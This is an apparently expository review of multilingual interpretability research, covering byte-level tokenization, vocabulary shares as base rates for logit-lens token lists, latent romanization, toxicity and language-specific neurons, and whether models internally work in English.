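A byte-level tokenizer has one token for each byte value and merges frequent byte sequences into longer tokens, as byte pair encoding merges letters. Common characters usually get their own token, while the tokenizer splits others into single bytes or longer fragments.

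Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, applied the logit lens to models translating the French word "préparation" into Chinese. The correct answer is 准备, and one of the tokens in their readouts is the byte E5. The code point of 准 is 51C6, and UTF-8 distributes its 16 bits over three bytes:

```
51C6    =      0101       000111       000110
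bytes   =  1110 0101    10 000111    10 000110
        =     E5           87           86
```

E5 fixes only the first four of the code point's 16 bits, so 4,096 code points share this first byte. All of them are Han characters, including 大 ("big"), 国 ("country") and 学 ("study"). The main Unicode block for Han has 20,992 code points, so E5 rules out about four fifths of them but barely narrows down the word. The next byte, 87, would leave 64 candidates.

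In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the first byte is even less informative. Every character in its main block begins with E0 A4 or E0 A5. For example, न ("na") is E0 A4 A8. E0 is the first byte of 2,048 code points, which include Bengali, Tamil, Thai and Tibetan characters, so a lens that returns E0 does not identify the script. A later byte such as 86 can occur in almost any script outside the one-byte range.

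Byte tokens can also be hard to recognize. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) explains that GPT-2's tokenizer and the many that copy its design store each byte as a printable stand-in character. The byte E0 becomes "à" and E5 becomes "å". If a tool prints these raw entries, a reader could mistake the first byte of a Hindi character for French.

The meaning of a byte's row depends on which characters the tokenizer splits. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran the tokenizer of Qwen3.8 on 540 MB of public text. In Chinese, more than 80% of the split characters were rare ones without their own token, such as 冢 ("burial mound"), whose first byte is also E5. They infer that the rows for these bytes mostly encode a position inside an uncommon character. E5 in a Qwen3.8 token list would therefore suggest a rare character, while in the translation example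 it begins an everyday word.

In all four models whose embeddings were examined, the 13 invalid bytes were the only bytes above 7F that had clearly received no training. Researchers can mask these bytes along with other under-trained tokens.

### How many tokens a word takes

Shravan counted tokens per word on FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in many languages. Hindi and Marathi both use Devanagari, and the other three Indian languages in the table have their own scripts.

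| Tokens per word | English | Hindi | Marathi | Tamil | Malayalam | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.00 | 2.36 | 3.33 | 4.83 |
| gpt-oss | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.57 | 3.15 | 3.50 | 6.79 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.27 | 1.94 | 3.14 | 3.59 | 4.74 | 18.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.23 | 2.95 | 4.27 | 4.92 | 7.94 | 7.61 |
| Qwen3 | 1.26 | 4.75 | 6.70 | 10.00 | 13.29 | 13.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.24 | 2.67 | 3.99 | 12.28 | 16.16 | 16.78 |

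The English column barely varies, while the Odia column varies almost fourfold. Mistral Nemo's vocabulary has no Odia-script tokens, so it encodes every Odia character as three bytes.

Some of the differences in tokens per word come from the languages themselves. Marathi needs 40% to 60% more tokens per word than Hindi, which uses the same script, and a single Malayalam word can express what takes several words in English. Comparing whole sentences avoids this problem. *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tokenizer of multilingual BERT needs 1.26 times as many tokens for a German sentence as for its English equivalent, and 2.19 times as many for Kannada. Across the models tested, the ratio stayed fairly close to 1 for languages in Latin script and varied widely for the others.

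For reading token lists, it matters more how many of the tokens are bytes from split characters. Zhang and colleagues measured this share on web text for three recent tokenizers:

| Bytes from split characters (% of tokens) | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.033 |
| Chinese | 0.44 | 0.79 | 2.16 |
| Hindi | 0.12 | 4.76 | 8.41 |
| Arabic | 0.21 | 0.14 | 22.5 |
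| Thai | 0.063 | 13.4 | 0.29 |
| Tamil | 0.62 | 12.7 | 41.9 |
| Amharic | 45.1 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

A Thai word that appears on a token list in MiniCPM5 may be impossible to show in MiniMax, even if both models have equivalent neurons. Findings may also fail to carry over between generations of one model family. *LangMAP* (2026) counts only 67 Devanagari tokens in the vocabulary that Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 share. Qwen3.8 has a much larger vocabulary and rarely splits a Hindi character.

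### Vocabulary shares and the base rate

A script with fewer tokens is less likely to appear among a vector's top tokens. If a script makes up a share s of the vocabulary and a token's script doesn't affect its ranking, the chance that none of the top 50 tokens belongs to that script is roughly (1 − s)^50. For a share of 1%, this is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

The counts in the table come from *LangMAP* and Shravan, and the last column applies the formula.

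| Vocabulary and script | Tokens | Share | Chance of none in a random top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5, Devanagari | 3 | 0.005% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3, Devanagari | 67 | 0.04% | 98% |
| Mistral Nemo, Tamil | 539 | 0.4% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2, Devanagari | 958 | 0.7% | 69% |
| Mistral Nemo, Devanagari | 1,569 | 1.2% | 55% |
| BLOOM, Devanagari | 16,189 | 6.5% | 4% |
| gpt-oss, Han | at least 15,872 | at least 7.9% | at most 2% |

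By comparison, every tokenizer in *LangMAP*'s count has tens of thousands of Latin tokens. In the gpt-oss vocabulary, at least 3.2% of tokens are in Korean script, 1.6% in Arabic, 1.4% in Cyrillic and 0.8% in Thai. These are minimums because they come from the list of tokens that Shravan deleted to make a smaller vocabulary, and that list covers only 38,345 of the roughly 69,000 tokens that were removed.

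A script's absence from a neuron's token list is therefore weak evidence that the neuron avoids that script. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that a neuron avoids a script that makes up 1% of the vocabulary or is indifferent to it. A neuron that avoids the script would always produce a list without it, and an indifferent neuron would do so 60% of the time. Seeing such a list raises the probability of avoidance only from 50% to 62%. Finding three or more tokens from the script would be more informative, since chance alone produces this in about 1.4% of lists.

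These calculations wrongly treat tokens as independent. The rows for one script may share a direction, in which case its tokens tend to appear together or not at all. Lists with none of the script's tokens, and lists with several, are then more common than the formula predicts. A better baseline is to project random vectors through the same unembedding and count the scripts on the resulting lists.

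In some models, most of the vocabulary is non-Latin. For example, 73% of the vocabulary of Sarvam-1, the model used in Indic-TunedLens, is in Indian scripts, so Indian-script tokens in its projection lists are unsurprising.

### Ranking each script separately

A researcher can also rank tokens within each script, so that Devanagari tokens, for example, don't compete with tens of thousands of Latin ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 tokens are Devanagari and a vector has no preference between scripts, the highest-ranked Devanagari token will on average be around rank 100, which is outside the usual list. If the separate Devanagari and Latin rankings both begin with words for animals, the neuron probably promotes words for animals in both scripts, even though the joint list would have made it look like an English neuron.

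However, a separate ranking for one script always has a top ten, even if the neuron suppresses the entire script. The list should therefore include each token's overall rank or score. About two Devanagari tokens would be in the overall top 200 by chance, so finding all of the Devanagari top ten there would suggest that the neuron favors the script, or at least these words.

Separate rankings also need a vocabulary with enough meaningful tokens. Qwen3 has only 67 Devanagari tokens, so it has to write Hindi almost character by character, and a ranking of characters is unlikely to reveal a topic. Bytes such as E0 don't belong to any one script, so they need a group of their own.

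### Script and language

Even a reliable preference for one script does not identify a language. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali all use Devanagari. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) had to sort its collection of sentences by script because they came without language labels. The Bengali script had exactly twice as many sentences as each of six other scripts, because both Bengali and Assamese use it.

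Latin script has the same problem on a larger scale. Zhong and colleagues found that Lucie-7B, a model trained on a balanced mix of English and French, sometimes gave English answers a higher probability than French ones on French prompts. They attribute this to words spelled the same in both languages.

Chinese and Japanese share many Han characters, so Zhong and colleagues restricted their test to 166 pairs of words with the same meaning but different characters, such as Chinese 音乐 and Japanese 音楽 ("music"). This restriction separates Japanese only from simplified Chinese, because a Japanese word can be identical to the traditional Chinese one, as 準備 ("preparation") is.

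In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (July 2026), Jinnai trained a model to write its reasoning in Japanese. Jinnai checked the written text for hiragana, a set of syllable signs that Chinese does not use, and found them in the reasoning on every benchmark question. This check could not reliably separate Japanese from Chinese in the logit lens output, because the lens returns single tokens and many Japanese words contain only Han characters, which Chinese also uses. Jinnai therefore reported only English against non-English tokens.

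In the last few layers, the trained model's readouts shifted toward non-English tokens, while its base model's shifted toward English. On inspection, the trained model's tokens looked mostly Japanese from the early layers on, and the comparison models had many Chinese tokens. Jinnai had no way to count the tokens in each language, and so does not conclude that the intermediate states favor Japanese over Chinese. Counting only tokens that contain kana (Japanese syllable signs) would give a minimum number of Japanese tokens.

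### Romanized words in RomanLens

Latin tokens can belong to a language that normally uses another script. When Llama-2 7B translates the French word "porte" ("door") into Hindi, the answer is दरवाजा, or "darwaza" in Latin letters. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) found Latin tokens such as "aza" in the logit lens at layers 20 to 29, before the Devanagari tokens appeared. They call this latent romanization.

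The researchers measured romanization across model layers for Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Georgian and Chinese, using Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The models translated words, repeated them or used them to fill a gap in a sentence. A generation step counted as romanized at a given layer if a piece of the romanized answer had a probability above 0.1. For the first token of a word, the piece had to come from the beginning of the romanized form, and for the last token, from the end. For tokens in between, it could come from any part. The researchers discarded words whose romanized pieces overlapped with the English or native ones.

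Romanized pieces appeared in every language except Chinese. In most languages, when the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B translated from English, they appeared in at most about 1% of cases at the first token of a word and up to 20% at the last. This is less than the paper's description of romanization as a bridge between concepts and native script would suggest. Because the model has to choose the word at the first token, where romanization was rare, the pattern looks more like a by-product of spelling out a word than a stage in choosing it.

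The matching rule is also loose because it accepts single letters. For "darwaza", an "a" at the last step would count as a match. A useful control would apply the same rule with the romanized form of an unrelated word.

A second experiment used activation patching on 200 samples. The model translated a Hindi word, written in either Devanagari or Latin letters, into Italian. Saji and colleagues copied the hidden states at the end of that word into another prompt, which asked for the Italian translation of a different, Malayalam word. They then measured how likely the model was to output the copied concept for each layer at which the patch began. The average curves for the two scripts were nearly identical, with a KL divergence below 0.01, and mixing several source languages gave the same result.

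This is good evidence that the model extracts similar meanings from both spellings. But the output was always Italian, so the experiment does not test whether a model uses Latin letters as an intermediate step when it writes Hindi.

Saji and colleagues also compared translation into native and romanized script. The lens detected the romanized answer one or two layers earlier. This may be partly because the measure adds up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the answer, and words in Latin script usually have more such tokens. For example, "p", "pu" and "push" all count toward "pushpam" ("flower").

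### Interventions in The Latin Substrate

*The Latin Substrate* (May 2026), partly by the same researchers, studies how models choose between scripts. It first applies the same lens measure to transliteration (rewriting a word in another script while keeping its sound). Llama and Aya models rewrote about 130 Malayalam words in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek. Romanized pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five scripts, more often than in the *RomanLens* tasks.

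Rates are hard to compare between scripts because the measure is a share of generation steps. If a Latin piece appears once per character, a script with one token per character scores 1, and a script with three byte tokens per character scores one third. The paper's illustration uses the older Llama-2 because the byte pieces in newer tokenizers make the readout hard to follow. The researchers describe the lens results as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence, and follow them with two interventions.

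In the first, they subtracted the average hidden state of 900 sentences in native script from that of the same sentences in Latin script. Adding this difference at every layer switched Hindi and Arabic answers to Latin script. Subtracting it switched romanized answers to native script somewhat more reliably. They then averaged the Hindi and Arabic directions and applied the result to other languages. Adding it usually turned Cyrillic, Greek or Thai output into Latin script. Subtracting it had less predictable effects. Polish sometimes drifted toward Cyrillic, Indonesian toward Thai, and French toward Arabic. The direction seems to separate Latin from other scripts without specifying a particular one.

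The second intervention looked for attention heads that control the script. The researchers copied the output of one head at a time between runs on the native and romanized versions of a sentence, and measured the effect on the next token:

```
margin = log( sum of exp(score) over native-script tokens )
       − log( sum of exp(score) over Latin-script tokens )
```

In Llama-3.1-8B, a few late heads strongly raised the margin when their outputs came from the native run. No head lowered it by a comparable amount. The researchers then copied the outputs of the top five heads while the model answered 70 other prompts.

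| Hindi answers that switched script (%) | First token only | Every token |
|---|---|---|
| Latin to Devanagari | 36 | 100 |
| Devanagari to Latin | 4 | 77 |

Setting the outputs of the top ten heads to zero switched 20% of Devanagari answers to Latin and no Latin answers to Devanagari. Doing the same to five random heads never switched the script. The paper concludes that a small set of heads produces non-Latin script, and that Latin is the default.

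Most of these tests check only the script of the answer, not its language. In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked for a short story in Marathi. With the heads patched, it writes in Latin letters, but in Hindi, and it tells a different story.

### Do Latin pieces appear because they have rows?

Like 什么意思 on Qwen's lists, the romanized pieces may appear only because no other token fits as well. If the vocabulary has a Latin token for "aza" but only single characters in Devanagari, the Latin token's row may match best even when the model is about to write Devanagari.

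Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, show that a model gives a string a higher probability when the string has its own token, and so its own row in the output matrix. They compared strings that had just made it into a vocabulary with similar strings that had just missed it. Having its own token made a string about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million parameters, and up to 17 times as probable in small models. They did not study intermediate layers, but vocabulary projection at those layers uses the same rows.

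The lack of romanized pieces in Chinese also fits this explanation, since Han characters often have their own tokens. Saji and colleagues suggest two other reasons, that Chinese writing is not alphabetic and that Chinese is well represented in training data. The available evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

But missing rows cannot be the whole explanation. The model outputs a native token at every generation step, so that token must have a row. When the lens ranks a Latin piece above it, the state at that layer matches the Latin row better. This argument is strongest when the native token is a whole character or word, because a byte's row also serves many unrelated characters, which makes the comparison less fair.

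*The Latin Substrate* measures the effects of its interventions on generated text, so these results don't depend on the lens. They support the view that the model's output defaults to Latin script, but they don't show that native words pass through a Latin spelling. The default could come partly from the vocabulary. If every token had the same score, a model with 40,000 Latin and 958 Devanagari tokens would be about 42 times as likely to continue in Latin script as in Devanagari. Any damage that makes the scores more equal would therefore favor Latin. Removing five random heads had no such effect, but the comparable ablation removed ten.

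Two experiments would test the explanation more directly. One would add rows for multi-character Devanagari pieces, as Kaplan and colleagues did for split words, and check whether the Latin pieces still rank first. The other would remove the direction for a romanized piece from the hidden state and check whether this lowers the native word's probability more than removing the direction for an unrelated Latin piece. Neither paper runs these experiments. The vocabulary probably explains some of the Latin pieces, but it is unclear how many.

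## Neurons and directions that serve several languages

A neuron can be multilingual in three senses. It can be active on text in several languages, which depends on its input weights. Its token list can contain words from several languages, which depends on its value vector and the unembedding. Or removing it can change a model's behavior in several languages, which depends on its input weights, its value vector, and how later layers respond.

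A neuron can be active in several languages, promote tokens from several languages, or affect the model's output in several languages, but none of these properties guarantees another. One neuron might be active at the end of sentences in every language but promote only English sentence openings such as "The" and "However". Another might be active only on Hindi text and promote words for "rain" in four languages. A third might have a token list of meaningless fragments and still affect the output in many languages, because it passes information to later layers.

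Evidence for the third sense often concerns a group of neurons rather than individual ones. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used English prompts to find 3,000 neurons tied to one type of fact, then switched them off. Accuracy on that type of fact fell in nearly all of the five other languages tested. This could happen even if some of the neurons mattered only in German and others only in Chinese.

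### Toxicity neurons in GPT-2

The most direct test of multilingual value vectors concerns toxic language and builds on an English experiment. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier, or probe, to separate toxic from harmless online comments using GPT-2 Medium's last-layer residual stream, averaged over all positions. The probe is a direction in the residual stream, so they could rank the model's value vectors by cosine similarity to it, and they extracted the top 128. One vector's token list includes "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense", and several others consist largely of obscenities.

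They then subtracted a scaled copy of one value vector from the last layer's residual stream while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. After the prompt "Holy", the model produced "Cow" instead of a swear word.

The result matches the token list partly because of how the test was designed. The test subtracted the vector at the last layer, where little or no computation remains to change the effect, so the subtraction mainly lowers the scores of the tokens ranked highest in the vector's list. The test also subtracted the vector whether or not the neuron was active, so it does not show how much toxicity the neuron causes in ordinary use.

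Lee and colleagues also trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred continuations more likely and rejected ones less likely. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, so the toxic value vectors and their token lists were practically unchanged. Toxicity fell because the neurons for those vectors became less active. A token list therefore can't show whether a model has had this kind of training.

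### The same search in a multilingual model

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used the same English training data on multilingual models. In mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over 17 languages. To find out why English training had this effect in other languages, they searched mGPT for toxic value vectors:

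1. Train a toxicity probe on English comments.
2. Rank all 196,608 value vectors by cosine similarity to the probe and keep the top 100.
3. Measure the activations of these 100 neurons while the model continues toxic English prompts, and keep those with a positive average.

Li and colleagues call the 36 remaining neurons the actual sources of toxicity. The probe had a validation accuracy of 94.3%, but about 90% of the comments in the dataset were non-toxic, so labeling every comment non-toxic would already be about 90% accurate.

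The paper prints the top 30 tokens for each of the 36 value vectors. One list from layer 14 contains English "failure" and "violation", Russian потери ("losses"), Chinese 严重 ("serious"), and 事故, which means "accident" in both Chinese and Japanese. Another has words for sex in English, Spanish, Russian and Arabic. So many words with related meanings are unlikely to appear together by chance, although a mixed vocabulary can put several scripts on one list by chance.

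Li and colleagues assigned a toxic theme to 20 of the 36 lists and marked the other 16 "N/A". Of the 18 vectors closest to the probe, 12 had lists with a theme, compared with 8 of the other 18. Three of the lists without a theme consist of capital letters or capitalized fragments such as "CA", "DE" and "KO", perhaps because angry commenters in the English training data often write in capitals.

Some of the themes also fit their lists only loosely. A list labelled "Exclamations" begins "aa", "ee", "uu", and one labelled "Legislation Terms" includes punctuation and 一般的 ("general"). The paper does not report how many lists from random vectors would receive a theme under the same procedure.

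For the main intervention, Li and colleagues lowered all 36 activations by a constant. Average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. In a second test, they added 5 to the activations of four neurons with sexual words on their lists. The model's continuation of the Spanish for "I want" changed from "to be you" to "to see my girl naked". The same change to the activations also produced sexual content in English, Chinese and French.

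### What the intervention shows about each list

Together, the 36 value vectors clearly can affect toxicity in many languages. But lowering an activation by a constant is different from removing the neuron. With m for the activation, v for the value vector and c for the constant:

```
original contribution:    m v
after the intervention:   (m − c) v  =  m v − c v
after removal:            0
```

The intervention adds the same term, −c v, whether the neuron was strongly active or inactive. It therefore steers the model away from 36 fixed directions and can push an activation well below zero. Setting the activations to zero would test more directly how much the neurons normally contribute.

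The main intervention also can't confirm any single token list, because it changes all 36 neurons together. A few vectors could cause most of the effect, and those marked "N/A" could contribute nothing or a great deal. The intervention doesn't show that a vector affects the languages on its list, either. Changing a neuron whose list is entirely English might reduce toxicity in Korean. Changing one neuron at a time would give 612 separate effects, one for each of the 36 neurons in each of the 17 languages, to compare with the languages on each list.

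The test with four neurons comes closer, since their lists share a theme and the output moved toward that theme in four languages. But the test does not separate the neurons' individual effects, and raising their activations by 5 may take them far beyond their usual range.

There is also evidence for the first sense. Before DPO, the 36 neurons had positive average activations on toxic prompts in many languages, and after DPO these averages fell in every language. But the probe and the activity test both used English, so the search would miss a neuron that promotes toxic words only in Hindi. It therefore cannot show what share of toxicity neurons is multilingual.

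DPO reduced toxicity least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. One reason might be that the English search missed some neurons. Li and colleagues suggest another reason, that mGPT's representations of these languages are less similar to its representations of English. Across languages, the reduction in toxicity correlated at 0.73 with how well the model's hidden states matched sentences to their English translations.

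### Neurons labelled by language

Other researchers look for neurons that serve only one language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the most common method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron, they measured the share of tokens on which it is active in each language, p, then calculated how evenly its activity is spread over the languages:

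```
share_k = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + ... )
LAPE    = − sum over languages k of  share_k × log(share_k)
```

With seven languages, a neuron equally active in all of them has a LAPE of about 1.95, and one active in a single language has a LAPE of 0. A neuron equally active in Chinese and Japanese but silent elsewhere has a LAPE of 0.69. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest values, excluding those that were seldom active in any language.

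A "language-specific" neuron can therefore serve more than one language, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also points out. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the method selected about 23,000 neurons, but the counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, an average of about 1.5 languages per neuron. Roughly a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped.

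The method selected only 836 neurons for English, compared with about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues speculate that a model's dominant language needs fewer dedicated neurons. The English count could also be low because neurons that help with English are active on other languages too, which would make their entropy too high for selection.

Setting the selected activations to zero mostly worsened the model's output in the intended language, though output in related languages also got worse. GPT-4 rated the model's French answers 4.19 out of 10 before any change, 2.50 with the French neurons set to zero and 2.57 with the Spanish ones set to zero. With the neurons for simplified Chinese set to zero, one answer mixed traditional characters with English phrases. Raising activations to their average for a language made the model more likely to answer in that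 language. For Indonesian, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99%.

A neuron's language label depends heavily on the method used to assign it. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) notes that the LAPE method is sensitive to its thresholds. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) also counts a neuron as specific to a language if its activation is unusually low in that language, so a "French" neuron can be one that is less active on French than on other languages.

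### Does editing these neurons have the expected effect?

If these neurons hold a model's ability in a language, setting them to suitable values might improve its performance in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025). They trained the models on English tasks, then tested them in other languages while overwriting the activations of the test language's neurons. The table gives Llama's percentage of exactly correct answers on a reading comprehension test, with neurons selected by LAPE.

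| Activations during the test | Vietnamese | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41 | 38 | 56 |
| Average for the language | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 90th percentile for the language | 31 | 36 | 3 |
| Zero | 32 | 23 | 33 |

Setting Chinese neurons to their own average on Chinese text did far more harm than setting them to zero. Many answers were probably still close to correct, since a score that gives credit for partly correct answers fell only from 77.5 to 62.8. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons also carry information about the task, which a fixed value erases.

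They also conclude that zeroing the neurons does not greatly reduce task performance. This holds for their test of whether one sentence follows from another, where Hindi accuracy fell only from 75.0% to 74.4%, but the zero row above shows clear losses on the other test. In Llama, zeroing neurons chosen by a second method, which mostly differ from the LAPE neurons, had little effect on either test.

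*Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that adding to activations or multiplying them works better than setting them to fixed values. These changes steered four models in 21 languages, on tasks including translation and question answering, and sometimes improved performance. When the researchers progressively switched off a language's neurons, the models fell back on other languages. Editing these neurons fairly reliably affects which language a model writes in, but the evidence that it improves the model's abilities in that language is mixed.

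This may be partly because the labels track script more than language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, applied LAPE to the same sentences in their native script and in Latin letters. LAPE selected almost entirely different neurons for the two versions of Hindi, and romanized text in general shared almost no neurons with English. Shuffling the words, which keeps the tokens but destroys the grammar, changed the selection much less.

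The larger models in the study could translate romanized text reasonably well, so a failure to understand it does not fully explain the low overlap. The low overlap also does not show that the models represent the meaning of each version separately, because LAPE picks the most language-selective neurons and leaves out most of those that could be active on both versions.

Verma and colleagues took the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that were selected only for native-script Hindi and replaced their activations with their averages on English text. The model began to write fluent English, and perplexity fell to 0.31 times its original value. They attribute the fall to the switch of language. This is puzzling if perplexity was measured on fixed Hindi sentences, because a model that has switched to English should assign those sentences lower probability. In Llama-3-8B, altering the corresponding neurons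 raised perplexity to 7.74 times its original value.

Script also seems to influence which neurons represent the same concept in different languages. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracked these neurons during the training of BLOOM-560M by measuring how well each neuron's activation predicted a concept. The sets of neurons that predicted best became more similar across languages during training, and related languages that share a script, such as Hindi and Marathi, formed small clusters.

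### Do activation labels and token lists agree?

Apparently nobody has compared LAPE labels with the token lists of the same neurons. There is good reason to expect disagreement, because in gated models Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active when its gate is positive, whatever the sign of the second factor. A neuron labeled "Chinese" could therefore have Chinese tokens at the top of its list but suppress them on Chinese text.

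The reliability of vocabulary projection also depends on the layer. About 7,000 of the 23,000 neurons identified in LLaMA-2 are in the second of its 80 layers, where the unembedding is a poor guide to what a value vector does. The projection is more likely to match the vector's effect in the last four layers, which each have more than 1,000 of these neurons.

A list of top tokens can also be misleading when both the activations and the projection are accurate. Suppose a neuron is active in English and Hindi passages about water, in a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are in Devanagari. Its top ten tokens are all English, from "water" to "rain". The Hindi word पानी ("water") ranks only 140th overall, but second among the Devanagari tokens. An unrelated Devanagari token would rank first or second in its script only 0.2% of the time.

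Now suppose the model is writing Hindi, and the neuron has an activation of 10. Ignoring normalization and treating all other static scores as zero, its direct effect is:

| Token | Overall rank | Static score | Probability without the neuron | Probability with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1 | 0.30 | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| पानी | 140 | 0.12 | 10% | 27% |
| All others | – | 0 | 89.99% | 73% |

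The neuron raises the score of "water" more than that of पानी, but "water" was so unlikely in the Hindi sentence that it remains unlikely. Almost all the change in probability goes to पानी. Someone who read only the top ten tokens would label this an English neuron, although its main effect here is to make a Hindi word more likely. LAPE would probably not label it, because little ordinary text is about water and the method excludes neurons that are rarely active.

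Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, connect a neuron's activity to what it writes without using token lists. For each language, they calculated the average hidden state at every layer. They then measured whether adding a neuron's contribution, m v, brings a state h closer to a chosen average:

```
score = average of [ cos(h + m v, target) − cos(h, target) ]
```

For neurons in layers 1 to 20, the target was an average over English and the other language, which the researchers treat as a shared region. For later layers, it was the average for the other language alone. In LLaMA3-8B, they set the 1,000 highest-scoring early neurons to zero, about 0.2% of all neurons. This greatly narrowed the gap in hidden-state similarity between translation pairs and unrelated sentence pairs. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

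Languages also shared more of the early neurons. The early sets for Dutch and Italian overlapped by 75% (shared neurons divided by all distinct neurons in the two sets), and the late sets by 51%. For Japanese and Korean, the overlaps were 51% and 37%. Activity in the late neurons was also more closely associated with the language of the text. So activation labels and output effects seem related, especially in late layers, but the score measures movement toward an average state, not which words a neuron promotes.

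### Reading one direction in 31 languages

A direction's token list may depend on the language of the text from which researchers extract it. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris examined a direction in Qwen3-32B that separates the model's default assistant behavior from role-play. In each of 31 languages, they subtracted the model's average state during role-play from its average state during ordinary answers.

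The cosine similarity between the English direction and those for other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Repeating the extraction gave a similarity of 0.969 between two English directions and 0.886 between two Swahili ones, so noise alone is unlikely to explain Swahili's low similarity to English.

The researchers read the directions through a Jacobian lens. They first ranked all tokens by their inner product with each direction, and "assistance" reached the top ten in 21 languages. The bottom of the list was mostly Chinese literary words, such as the word for "eternal", and German erotic vocabulary. They also approximated each direction as a sum of a few token directions. The first token chosen was "recommendations" in 15 languages and "policies" in 11, including Hindi. The logit lens returned nothing interpretable in any language.

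English words at the top of the list for a Hindi direction do not show that Qwen's assistant persona is English. Both averages come from text in the same language, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what identifies that language. Qwen3 also has so few Devanagari tokens that a Hindi word for "recommendations" is unlikely to appear on the list. This reason is weaker for Russian and Japanese, whose top tokens were also English. The text used to fit the lens could also bias it toward English.

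Directions can also differ greatly even when their lists of top tokens are similar. The directions for the nine languages with the least web text had an average cosine similarity of 0.577 to the English direction, but six of them still had "recommendations" or "policies" as their first token. At that similarity, only a third of a direction's squared length lies along the English direction, and there is little to learn about the rest from a few top tokens. Steering along a language's own direction had a somewhat different effect from steering along the English one.

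The repeated German and Chinese words need a further check. "Erotische" was among the lowest-scoring tokens in 28 of the 31 languages. Its recurrence may reflect a real association with role-play, or this lens may rank the token near the extremes for many unrelated directions. Applying the same lens to random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

Tokenization may also affect the directions themselves. In languages that Qwen's tokenizer splits more finely, each average includes more fragments that carry little meaning on their own. Tokens per character correlated at −0.875 with similarity to English, and remained significant in a regression alongside each language's share of web pages, which was also significant. Tokenization may therefore account for some of the difference between languages, but probably not all of it.

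### One neuron, two tokenizers

None of the neuron studies above compares readings of the same neuron across tokenizers. *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2025) also mentions no such comparison in its overview of work on neuron activations. It is therefore unclear how often a neuron that looks English under one vocabulary would look multilingual under another.

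Comparing one neuron under two tokenizers is difficult because a model normally has only one. Two models with different tokenizers also have different neurons, and matching them would require assumptions about which ones correspond. It would be simpler to keep the model's weights fixed and add unembedding rows for whole words in the underrepresented scripts, as Kaplan and colleagues did for Arabic. Each value vector would then have one list from the old vocabulary and one from the new. The new rows would first need testing on ordinary text, since a poorly fitted row for पानी could change the list for reasons unrelated to the neuron.

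## Does an English readout show that a model works in English?

Most research on whether multilingual models work internally in English projects whole hidden states, not single neurons. When Llama-2 7B translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, its final layer ranks 花 ("flower") first, but the logit lens returns the English word "flower" at several earlier layers. A common conclusion is that English is the model's latent language, meaning the language that a probe attributes to its intermediate states. The conclusion depends on four premises:

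- The lens reads the layer faithfully.
- An English token is a sign of English, and not of a language-neutral concept whose vector happens to lie near an English row.
- The words that the researchers look for give each language a fair chance.
- Later layers use the content that the lens decodes.

An English readout is not enough to conclude that a model works in English. For example, the text used to fit a lens can change the language of its top tokens, and romanized pieces can appear partly because other scripts have few tokens in the vocabulary.

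### Llama-2 and single-token Chinese words

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, ran what they believe was the first empirical test. They used all three sizes of Llama-2, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. Many tokens belong to several languages ("an" is common in English, French and German), so they wrote prompts with one obvious next word in one known language. In the translation task, the model translates a word after seeing four others with their translations. In the repetition task, it repeats a word. In the cloze task, it names something from a description, such as "ball" for an object used in soccer and basketball.

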